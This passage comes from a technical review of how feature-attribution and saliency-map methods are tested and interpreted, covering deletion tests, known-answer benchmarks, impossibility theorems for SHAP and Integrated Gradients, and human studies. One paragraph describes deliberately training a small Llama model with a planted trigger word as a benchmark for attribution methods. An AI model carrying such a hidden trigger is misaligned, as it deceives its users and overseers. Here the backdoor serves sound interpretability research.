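where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps. They removed pixels either from the highest score down, where a large fall is good, or from the lowest score up, where a small fall is good.

Replacing the highest-scoring pixels first and replacing the lowest-scoring pixels first gave opposite rankings. With the average colour as filler, gradient times input ranked first in the first order and last in the second. The edge detector was among the best in the second order, although it ignores the network. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to the filler. Average colour does little damage to flat areas, which an edge detector scores low. It also doesn't erase an edge, because a line of replaced pixels still marks where the edge was. When they used random colours instead, SHAP ranked first instead of gradient times input.

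To compare rankings across images they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image ranks the methods in the same order, and 0 means that the order is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had made the rankings look more consistent by losing so regularly.

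Tomsett and colleagues present this as an illustration from one small network, not a general law, but it still means that a published average is a poor reason to trust a method on a given scan. Even a highly consistent score may not be valid, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out. A score that ranked the edge detector first on every image would have an excellent alpha but wouldn't be valid.

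### Benchmarks with known answers

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, but there is no consensus on which to use. A basic obstacle is that nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network, so when a map looks wrong, the method may have failed or the model may be using something odd.

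One way around this is to build a network by hand so that its mechanism is known. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a series of simple behaviors, much as programmers write small tests for each part of a program. In one, a second feature cancels the effect of the first, as when a normal temperature is uninformative because the patient has taken a fever drug. In another, a value of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero does. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, so 0 is perfect.

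| Behavior | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Zero carries meaning | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
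| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do best on most of these tests, and Shapley sampling, which averages over random orders of adding the features, does best on cancellation. KernelSHAP does much worse than Shapley sampling although both estimate Shapley values, so most of the gap must come from how accurately each method estimates them. The benchmark also revealed a bug in Captum, a widely used software library, where DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a test where the method as originally designed has an error of 0.

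The methods rank quite differently on text. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama language model to give one fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Removing one word at a time scored 1.00, meaning that all of the attribution fell on the trigger. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Lee and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients scored low because it follows a straight path between two word vectors, and the points in between aren't words. On BERT, Integrated Gradients had responded to randomized weights immediately, so passing that test doesn't guarantee that a method will find the word that determines the output.

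Finding the trigger by removing single words is easy here because there is only one. If the trigger appeared twice, this method could miss both copies, as one-at-a-time tests do with redundant features. The result also depends on how strictly the model's output follows the trigger. No method scored above 0.08 on a version of the model trained more loosely.

He and colleagues use planted triggers differently. They save copies of a network as it gradually learns to respond to a trigger, then correlate the strength of the response with the share of the trigger that the map covers. In their example, the gradient map reached 0.98 and LIME 0.61. These tests also favoured Integrated Gradients on complex data, where every method had looked poor in deletion tests. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of coverage, so a map whose coverage rose only from 1% to 5% could still score close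 to 1.

Knowing how a model works doesn't always settle which attribution is correct. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit differently. Replacing one feature at a time with 0 gives a third answer, 1 and 1, because the output falls from 1 to 0 whichever feature is replaced. Lee and colleagues derive their answers by setting features to a baseline, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also defines importance by intervening on parts of the input. These definitions are sensible, but they favour methods that work in a similar way.

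The broadest recent comparison on photographs is Kavak and Wachinger's *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), which tested 15 methods on three datasets and two kinds of network, using nine measures. It has no known answers for which pixels matter, and it relies mostly on removing pixels. Integrated Gradients averaged over 16 baselines of random noise came first on seven measures and second on the other two. Compared with a black baseline, it cut the deletion area from 0.26 to 0.09 and raised the insertion area from 0.28 to 0.46. It also beat recent methods that use an image generator to find a curved path from baseline to input. Maps made with straightened versions of those paths were about as good or better, so the gain had come from the noise baseline.

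The tests may have favoured the winning noise baseline, because they filled deleted pixels with the average colour, and the noise averages out near mid-grey, which is closer to that filler than black is. Even the best method only weakly predicts the effect of replacing a given set of pixels. One of the nine measures adds up the scores of a random group of pixels and correlates the total with the drop in output when those pixels are replaced. The correlation was 0.21 for the best method and 0.02 for the black baseline.

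### Which test answers which question

Deletion is the most direct of these tests for one map of one model, provided that the filler makes a change the user cares about. If the user is worried about a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, the tester should paint over the stamp with plausible background and do the same to other areas of equal size and shape. The other tests help people choose a method before they rely on its maps.

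| Question | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map reflect the picture or its encoding? | Input shift, with the baseline shifted too | Whether the marked pixels matter |
| Does a negligible change to the picture change the map? | Slightly noisy copies, with the logits recorded | Whether an accurate map of this model would be unstable as well |
| Would another method tell a different story? | Top-$k$ overlap and rank correlation, compared with chance | Which method is right |
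| Does this model's output depend on these pixels? | Deletion and insertion, compared with random areas of the same shape | What a different filler would do |
| Does the task need the information in these pixels? | Retraining, compared with random masks of the same shape | Whether the original model used it |
| Can the method, as coded, recover a mechanism that is known? | Hand-built networks and planted triggers | How it behaves on a larger network with an unknown mechanism |

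## What a high, low or zero score implies about the model

Even when a map passes every check so far, its reader still has to work out what a score implies about the model. People commonly take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. For example, *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive Shapley value means that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results.

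Both inferences are false in general, and very small models are enough to refute them.

### Three models with one feature

Take a model with a single feature $x$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then leaves only one possible score, $f(1) - f(0)$, so Integrated Gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT all agree. Consider three such models:

$$A(x) = \tfrac12 x, \qquad B(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad C(x) = 2x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

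| Model | Output at 0, ½ and 1 | Score | Slope at the input | Effect of raising x from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| B | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.2 |

A and B have the same positive score, but raising $x$ raises A's output and lowers B's. C has a score of zero, but its output is more sensitive to $x$ at the input than the output of either A or B.

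The scores do correctly measure the effect of setting $x$ back to 0, which would lower the output of A and B by 0.5 and leave the output of C unchanged. With several features, even this interpretation can fail. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

A nonzero score can be misleading too. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two switches is on. In the case being explained, the first is on and the second is off. While the first stays on, the second cannot change the output. If each switch is on half the time in the data, SHAP still gives the second a score of −1/8, because it also averages over cases where the first is off. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) collects cases of this kind. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024)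 proves that for every even number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a function for which SHAP gives both a score of 0 to a relevant feature and a nonzero score to an irrelevant one.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, proved that such failures are the rule for a large class of methods. They treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. The user has an input and wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and follows some rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. If $\mathcal F_0$ contains the models that fit the null hypothesis and $\mathcal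 F_1$ those that fit the alternative, the quality of the rule depends on two numbers:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting a false one. Both refer to the worst model in the set (the infimum, inf, is in effect a minimum). A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the model and rejects with probability $\tau$ gets a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat this:

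$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

Here, "linear" means only that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear in this sense and complete.

The theorem assumes that the feature can move by $\delta$ in both directions and that the baseline lies outside this window at least some of the time. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the window is enough. A black baseline works for bright pixels, but it falls inside the window for nearly black ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the window with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can do this because they can represent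 any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

The proof constructs two models that differ in the respect the user cares about but get the same score. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the window runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the window, the rising model equals $x$ and the falling model equals $2 - x$. To the left of the window, each model follows a straight line from the value 1 at $x = 0$ to its value at the window's edge. The rising model therefore drops from 1 to 0.8 before climbing, while the falling model climbs from 1 to 1.2 before dropping. Both models output 1 at the input and at the baseline, so completeness gives both a score of $1 - 1 = 0$.

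Any rule therefore rejects with the same probability, $h(0)$, for both models. Its specificity is at most $1 - h(0)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(0)$, so they can't add up to more than 1. Choosing a different value at $x = 0$ can give both models any other score. For example, a value of −4 gives a score of 5. When the baseline is a distribution, the same construction works on the model's average output. The added lines have slopes of only ±0.25, flatter than the models inside the window, which illustrates why limiting steepness doesn't make the inference valid.

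Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the theorem from single features, such as pixels, to groups whose effects inside the window add up. The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM.

### Why the gradient works for very small changes

The gradient is 0.5, −1 and −2 for the three models above, and its sign is correct each time. Because the gradient is the rate of change at the input, it accurately predicts the effect of a small enough step. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient-based test can reach a specificity and a sensitivity of 1 when the user asks whether a sufficiently small step matters. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this task however small the step is, because their scores still depend on the distant baseline.

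How small the step must be depends on the model. Their proposition sets one $\delta$ for a whole class of models, but the proof finds a $\delta$ for one model at a time, and a model can be flat at the input and have a spike right next to it. The gradient becomes dependable if something limits how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, then

$$\big|f(x+h) - f(x) - h f'(x)\big| \le \tfrac12 \beta h^2,$$

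and the sign of the gradient is right for every step smaller than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. With a slope of −2 and $\beta = 10$, that means steps below 0.4.

A ReLU network has no such $\beta$, since its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The gradient is exact up to the next jump and can be wrong beyond it. For photographs the jumps can be very close. Smilkov and colleagues found that derivatives swung widely under noise too faint to see. Painting over a hospital's stamp on an X-ray changes the image far more than such noise does, so the gradient may not predict the effect.

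### Whether real networks are this bad

A fair objection is that the theorem concerns worst cases. Its proof needs only two contrived models, whereas a user has one model produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests must also hold for every model that fits the null hypothesis. That justifies their definitions, but it doesn't show that trained networks behave like the contrived ones. Their average-case calculation and experiments bear more directly on that question.

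The calculation uses models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1. With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate above a quarter for every $n$ of 2 or more, provided that $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline. The proof also requires the baseline to average 0, a condition that the printed statement omits. If the baseline is always 0.8, which breaks this condition, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

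The researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, about wine, credit applications, chess, proteins and abalone, and three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 20 test examples from each dataset and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Running the network on 20 such copies showed whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, which matters to people who want a different decision. It also showed whether the output varied unusually widely, meaning more than in 80% of a comparison sample. The researchers then tried to predict the direction from the signed score and the amount of variation from the score's size, using 40 different cut-offs.

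SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, which Bilodeau and colleagues attribute to the simpler networks that such data requires. On image data, all the methods performed close to guessing.

The results on tabular data are more convincing. Simpler methods sometimes succeeded there, so the task could be solved from attributions, and the failure belongs to SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The image results are harder to interpret. The researchers sampled ten pixels instead of testing the bright regions that a person would look at, and changing one pixel barely affects an image classifier. When they tried smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. The gradient should do well on small changes, so its poor result on images may partly reflect how little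 the output changed.

A SHAP score can still point in the right direction, but it is weak evidence about the effect of changing a feature unless the user also knows something about the model, such as that it is nearly linear.

### When a feature scores zero on the whole dataset

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly 0 on all the data even though the model clearly depends on it. Scientists assume otherwise when they average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with low averages.

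Their example uses data on a ring, but a table with eight cells shows the same thing. Feature 1 takes the values 1 to 4 and feature 2 takes the values A and B. Each cell gives the model's output for one combination, and brackets mark the four combinations that never occur in the data. The other four are equally common.

| | Feature 1 = 1 | Feature 1 = 2 | Feature 1 = 3 | Feature 1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
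| **Feature 2 = A** | 1 | −1 | (0) | (0) |
| **Feature 2 = B** | (−3) | (3) | 0 | 0 |

In the example (1, A), if feature 2 is already known, adding feature 1 moves the output from the average of row A, which is 0, to 1. If feature 1 is added first, it moves the output from the overall average of 0 to the average of 1 and −3, which is −1. SHAP averages the two contributions, 1 and −1, and gives feature 1 a score of 0. Feature 1 also scores 0 in the other three examples, even though changing it from 1 to 2 with feature 2 at A moves the output from 1 to −1.

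The cancellation depends on the bracketed outputs. SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, where the model's output can be anything. Shuffling each column of the data separately makes these combinations appear, and the scores can then be computed on the shuffled table. In the example, (1, B) now appears and feature 1 scores −2 on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature that scores 0 on every combination shuffling can produce has no influence on any of them, and that a small average score limits the loss from removing the feature. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, even where it estimates Shapley values badly.

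This makes low averages safe to act on for tabular data. It helps much less with photographs, because shuffling each pixel position separately turns them into noise, and users rarely want to know how a classifier responds to noise.

### Asking the model directly

Whoever can compute SHAP values can also run the model, and can therefore change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and work out the cost of a guarantee. To find out whether $k$ features matter, the user draws $n$ random settings of those features within the range $\delta$ and runs the model on each. If the output ever changes, the model depends on the features. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the largest change in any feature, and the user only cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$. The test then never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

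$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{k}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.4. For a single feature, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. Reaching 90% takes about 22,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels and about 210 million for one of twenty pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no other way of choosing the runs does much better in the worst case, unless the user knows more about the model.

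Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the largest change in output occurs well inside the range. If it occurs in a corner, with all ten pixels at their extreme values, the fraction drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and testing the ten pixels takes about 22 million runs. Adding the corners to the random settings would catch the most obvious of these cases with few extra runs.

The computation is large because it covers every possible change at once. A doctor who wants to know whether the stamp on a particular X-ray affected its diagnosis needs to test only one change, by running the model once with the stamp painted over. If the output changes, that proves the model depends on those pixels. Otherwise, the doctor has learned only that this replacement made no difference, and extending the conclusion to other replacements requires a value for $L$, which users of a large network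 seldom have.

### What a user must know about the model beforehand

Research from 2025 tries to identify the assumptions that would make scores useful again. *VARSHAP* (2025) attributes SHAP's problems to its dependence on the model's behavior far from the input, and proposes a local score based on variance. Locality alone isn't enough, though, because gradients are also local and spikes can still make them misleading.

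*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) represents what the user already knows as a class of models that might be the one in use. The prediction rules out every model in the class that gives a different output for the input, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if, with some positive probability, it rules out a previously possible pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

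| Method | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its slope | differentiable, with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |

For the gradient, the proof adds a tiny wiggle to the model's function at the input, which can give the gradient any value without changing any prediction on the sample. For SHAP, the proof uses the fact that the scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can reproduce any predictions on the sample inside tiny regions that share no feature value with the input, without changing the scores, but a tree of limited depth doesn't have enough branches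 to do this.

The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave image classifiers to future work. A score counts as informative even if it only excludes some behavior in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, which is not enough for a user who wants to infer the direction of an effect. Still, the advice to report a score together with what is known about the model's smoothness or depth seems right.

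Taimeskhanov and Garreau change the attribution method instead. They keep linearity and drop completeness. Their starting point is the simplest possible model, which outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Once someone has decided what scores the features of such a model should get, linearity and a continuity condition fix the scores for every continuous model, because sums of boxes can approximate it. The score of feature $j$ always comes out as a weighted total of the model's outputs,

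$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y),$$

where the measure $\mu_{j,x}$ says how much weight each possible input $y$ receives. For a ReLU network, the integral becomes a sum over the regions in which the network is linear.

The weights determine what the score measures. Spreading the weight evenly over all inputs that share feature $j$'s value gives the model's average output at that value. Putting weight +1 on the input with the feature raised by $h$ and −1 on the input with it lowered by $h$ gives the difference between the model's outputs on those two inputs, which shows whether moving from the lower value to the higher one raises the output. The framework doesn't specify which weights are right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take a first step towards optimising them against an evaluation measure, but their main theorem on this covers linear models and requires knowing which features are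 important. Sarpong and Commey likewise conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, and they ask authors to report those assumptions.

### Correlated features and retrained models

People also use scores to rank features, and often read the ranking as a fact about the task: income matters more than debt, say. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on such rankings when features are correlated. Their theorem concerns global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and it compares models that come from repeated training. They want a ranking to have three properties:

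- Faithful: it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher importance.
- Stable: it is the same for all the retrained models.
- Complete: it orders every pair of features. This has nothing to do with attributions that sum to a difference in outputs.

Suppose two features, $j$ and $k$, are correlated, and some training runs give $j$ the higher importance while others give it to $k$. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, that order is the same for every model. But a ranking that is faithful to a model that favors $k$ must place $k$ above $j$, so the ranking can't be complete, stable and faithful at once.

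The proof is this short because it relies heavily on the supposition, and whether that holds is largely an empirical question. Caraker and colleagues argue that the supposition must hold when the features are interchangeable and the training procedure is random and treats them alike, though they call one step of that argument informal. For neural networks, they state the result only for training that makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

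The instability fades when the features differ in their effects, unless they are very highly correlated. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, two equally important features swapped places in about half the comparisons between retrained models, but a difference of 0.2 between their effects stopped the swapping. With a correlation of 0.99, they still swapped 48% of the time when one effect was three times the other. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the paper reports a rate of 48% in one table and 0% in another, so the evidence for correlations between 0.7 and 0.99 is unreliable.

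The theorem leaves a single saliency map for a single model untouched, because nobody asks such a map to be stable across retraining. It also doesn't show that SHAP computes anything wrongly. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the earlier theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the earlier theorem is about what a user can infer from them.)

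Individual maps can vary with retraining too. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from networks trained on the same electrocardiograms with different random seeds. All the networks were accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was only 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter.

Someone checking the one network that a hospital has installed needs only that network's map, so it doesn't matter if another network's map differs. But a researcher who wants to learn which part of the heartbeat signals a disease cannot rely on one network. To rank features, Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least 25 models, averaging their importance scores and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, which may not match what the model making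 the decisions uses.

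## Reading the map in human terms: pixels and concepts

People who look at a saliency map rarely care about the pixels themselves. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfinch" and the map is bright over the wing. A birdwatcher would want to know whether what mattered was the yellow, the barred feathers, the wing's outline, or only its position in the picture. The map can't show which, because it assigns importance to places, and all of these properties occupy the same place.

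### Where and what

An example with four pixels shows the problem. Three models each give an output of 2 for a strip of alternating bright and dark pixels, encoded as (1, 0, 1, 0). One model adds up brightness, one detects stripes, and one depends only on the first and third positions.

| Model | Formula | Output for (1, 0, 1, 0) | Output for (1, 1, 1, 1) | Output for (0, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
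| Brightness | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stripes | $\lvert x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 \rvert$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Position | $x_1 + x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a black baseline give the first strip the map (1, 0, 1, 0) under all three models, as does gradient times input. The plain gradient distinguishes the models better, because its signs alternate for the stripe detector and are all positive for the brightness model. But taking absolute values, as is common for photographs, removes that difference.

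The models' outputs on the other two strips do separate them. The same approach works for the goldfinch. A researcher can recolour the wing, smooth out its feathers or move the bird, and run the classifier after each change. The map is still useful because it suggests which part of the picture to edit.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) presents saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. The map for the class "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the first map would probably accept it, since it marks the dog. Rudin therefore objects to the habit of showing only the map for the correct class. The maps for all the classes could be identical, and the model could be wrong every time, but the one map shown would still look convincing.

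This example combines two problems. Some methods, including most kinds of modified backpropagation, give nearly the same map for every class, which Rudin attributes to the tendency of maps to highlight edges. A better method would fix that. But even a correct map could look the same for both classes if the fur on the dog's muzzle raised one logit and the muzzle's long, narrow shape raised the other.

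Subtracting the flute map from the husky map can help. If the method satisfies linearity, the result is the map for the difference between the two logits, which bears more directly on why the model chose one class over the other. The subtraction has to use the original attribution scores, before software rescales them for display. But if one map is a multiple of the other, their difference has the same pattern.

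Rudin accepts that saliency maps can show which parts of an image the classifier does not use. Even this slightly overstates what the maps can show, because a feature with a score of zero can still change the output.

### What a pixel refers to

In a table of loan applications, the third column might be income for every applicant, so its attribution scores all concern income. But a pixel can show different things in different images. The one in row 80 and column 112 may fall on a cat's ear in one photograph and on a curtain in the next. Averaging the saliency maps of a thousand cat photographs therefore mixes scores for ears, curtains and sofas, unless the images are aligned, as MNIST digits roughly are.

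*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) describes the mismatch between pixels and concepts in terms of two vector spaces. The model's state is a point in a space $E_m$, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations. People think in a space $E_h$, whose axes are concepts, meaning properties they have words for. An interpretation is a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. A saliency map is expressed in $E_m$, as scores on pixels, so the viewer has to supply $g$ by translating those scores into concepts.

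Kim and colleagues illustrate this with saliency maps for two photographs of cats. The ears are brighter in one map than in the other, but this difference doesn't show how important ears are for the class "cat". To find out, a viewer would have to go through many photographs, decide which pixels in each belong to an ear, and decide how bright those pixels must be to count.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the gap between pixels and concepts is not wide for images, because the ambiguity of an image patch is bounded. If a map highlights a dog's ear, the ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, or simply as an ear, but an observer can usually list these possibilities, and they are closely related. They therefore consider patches useful, if imperfect, units of explanation.

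That seems fair for someone who only wants a rough idea of the model. It helps a developer less, because a classifier that depends on the colour of an ear will fail on different dogs from one that depends on its shape. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still describes standard saliency maps as showing which regions matter but not what about them matters. Its method attaches concepts such as "yellow beak" to the marked regions, although concept-based methods need checks of their own.

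### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested how well people can infer concepts from the pixels a saliency map highlights. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each picture. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit".

Researchers trained four networks at different noise levels, then tested each on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been able to use the picture. By this standard, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, the picture became more important as the noise increased.

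The researchers then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each person saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each task consisted of four pictures with their maps. The person rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, on ten-point scales, and their confidence on a five-point scale.

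People using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or favored the wrong one. Whenever one method's maps led people to the right answer, the other method's maps did not. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

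Fifty people did six tasks each, which gives 300 answers. If the answers were independent, chance could move the result by about six percentage points in either direction, so the maps helped only a little, if at all.

The ground truth is less certain for the network trained without noise. In its training data, the picture and the caption each predict the class perfectly, so a network that stays accurate without captions might also have stayed accurate without pictures. The test shows that the picture was sufficient, but not that it mattered more than the caption. This objection doesn't apply to the network trained with 100% noise, because its captions carried no information about the class. Yet people who saw that network's saliency maps for cabs noticed no difference in importance between the picture and the caption.

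Kim and colleagues present the experiment as a test of concepts, but the caption and the rest of the picture occupy separate regions, so the maps failed on a question about location. Viewers probably had trouble adding up the scores. A caption is a small area full of sharp edges, which Integrated Gradients can reproduce regardless of what the network has learned, while the evidence for a cab may be spread over many fainter pixels. Nobody can sum thousands of scores by eye, but completeness makes the sum meaningful for Integrated Gradients, so anyone comparing two regions should use software to total the scores in each instead of judging by brightness.

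### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Researchers also rely on their own expectations when they interpret highlighted pixels as concepts. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied saliency maps for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found a total of 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about such agents.

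Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, beyond pointing out bright regions, but only three of them came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, because nobody has said what observation would show that it hadn't.

Atrey and colleagues therefore put claims into a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. They then changed the game in Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object, and recomputed the maps. Moving a wall of bricks this way produces a valid game state, whereas most saliency methods for agents change pixels, for example by blurring a small area, and so produce screens that the game could never display. If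 the map reflects what the agent has learned about an object, the saliency should follow the object when it moves.

They tested three claims in this way, with maps based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

The first claim was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a famous account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. The tunnel's saliency fell when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall left and rose when they shifted it right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

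In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score was often as bright as the player's figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward, so the agent did depend on the score display. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and its small changes were only weakly correlated with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The maps correctly highlighted the score as something the agent relied on, but they didn't show how the agent used it or which changes would hurt the agent's performance.

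The third claim came from watching the maps, where enemies in Amidar seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. Two were near −0.3, in the direction the claim predicts, so Atrey and colleagues go too far when they see no relationship in these figures. Moving the enemies was a clearer test, and the correlations then lay between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance itself had almost no effect on saliency.

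The Breakout experiment also has a gap, because it measured the tunnel's saliency after the move but not whether the agent still aimed at the tunnel. An agent could aim at tunnels wherever they appear and still have saliency maps that vary for other reasons. The result therefore shows that we can't infer from the map that the agent aims at tunnels, although it could still do so. Testing this would require moving the tunnel and counting how often the agent sends the ball through it.

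Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. This is good advice, but it is easier to follow in a game than with a photograph, because moving an object in a photograph requires inventing the background behind it.

### When the location is enough

Some users need only the location. If a map marks a spot on a chest scan, a radiologist can look at that spot and judge whether it contains a lesion, even if the map doesn't show what the network detected.

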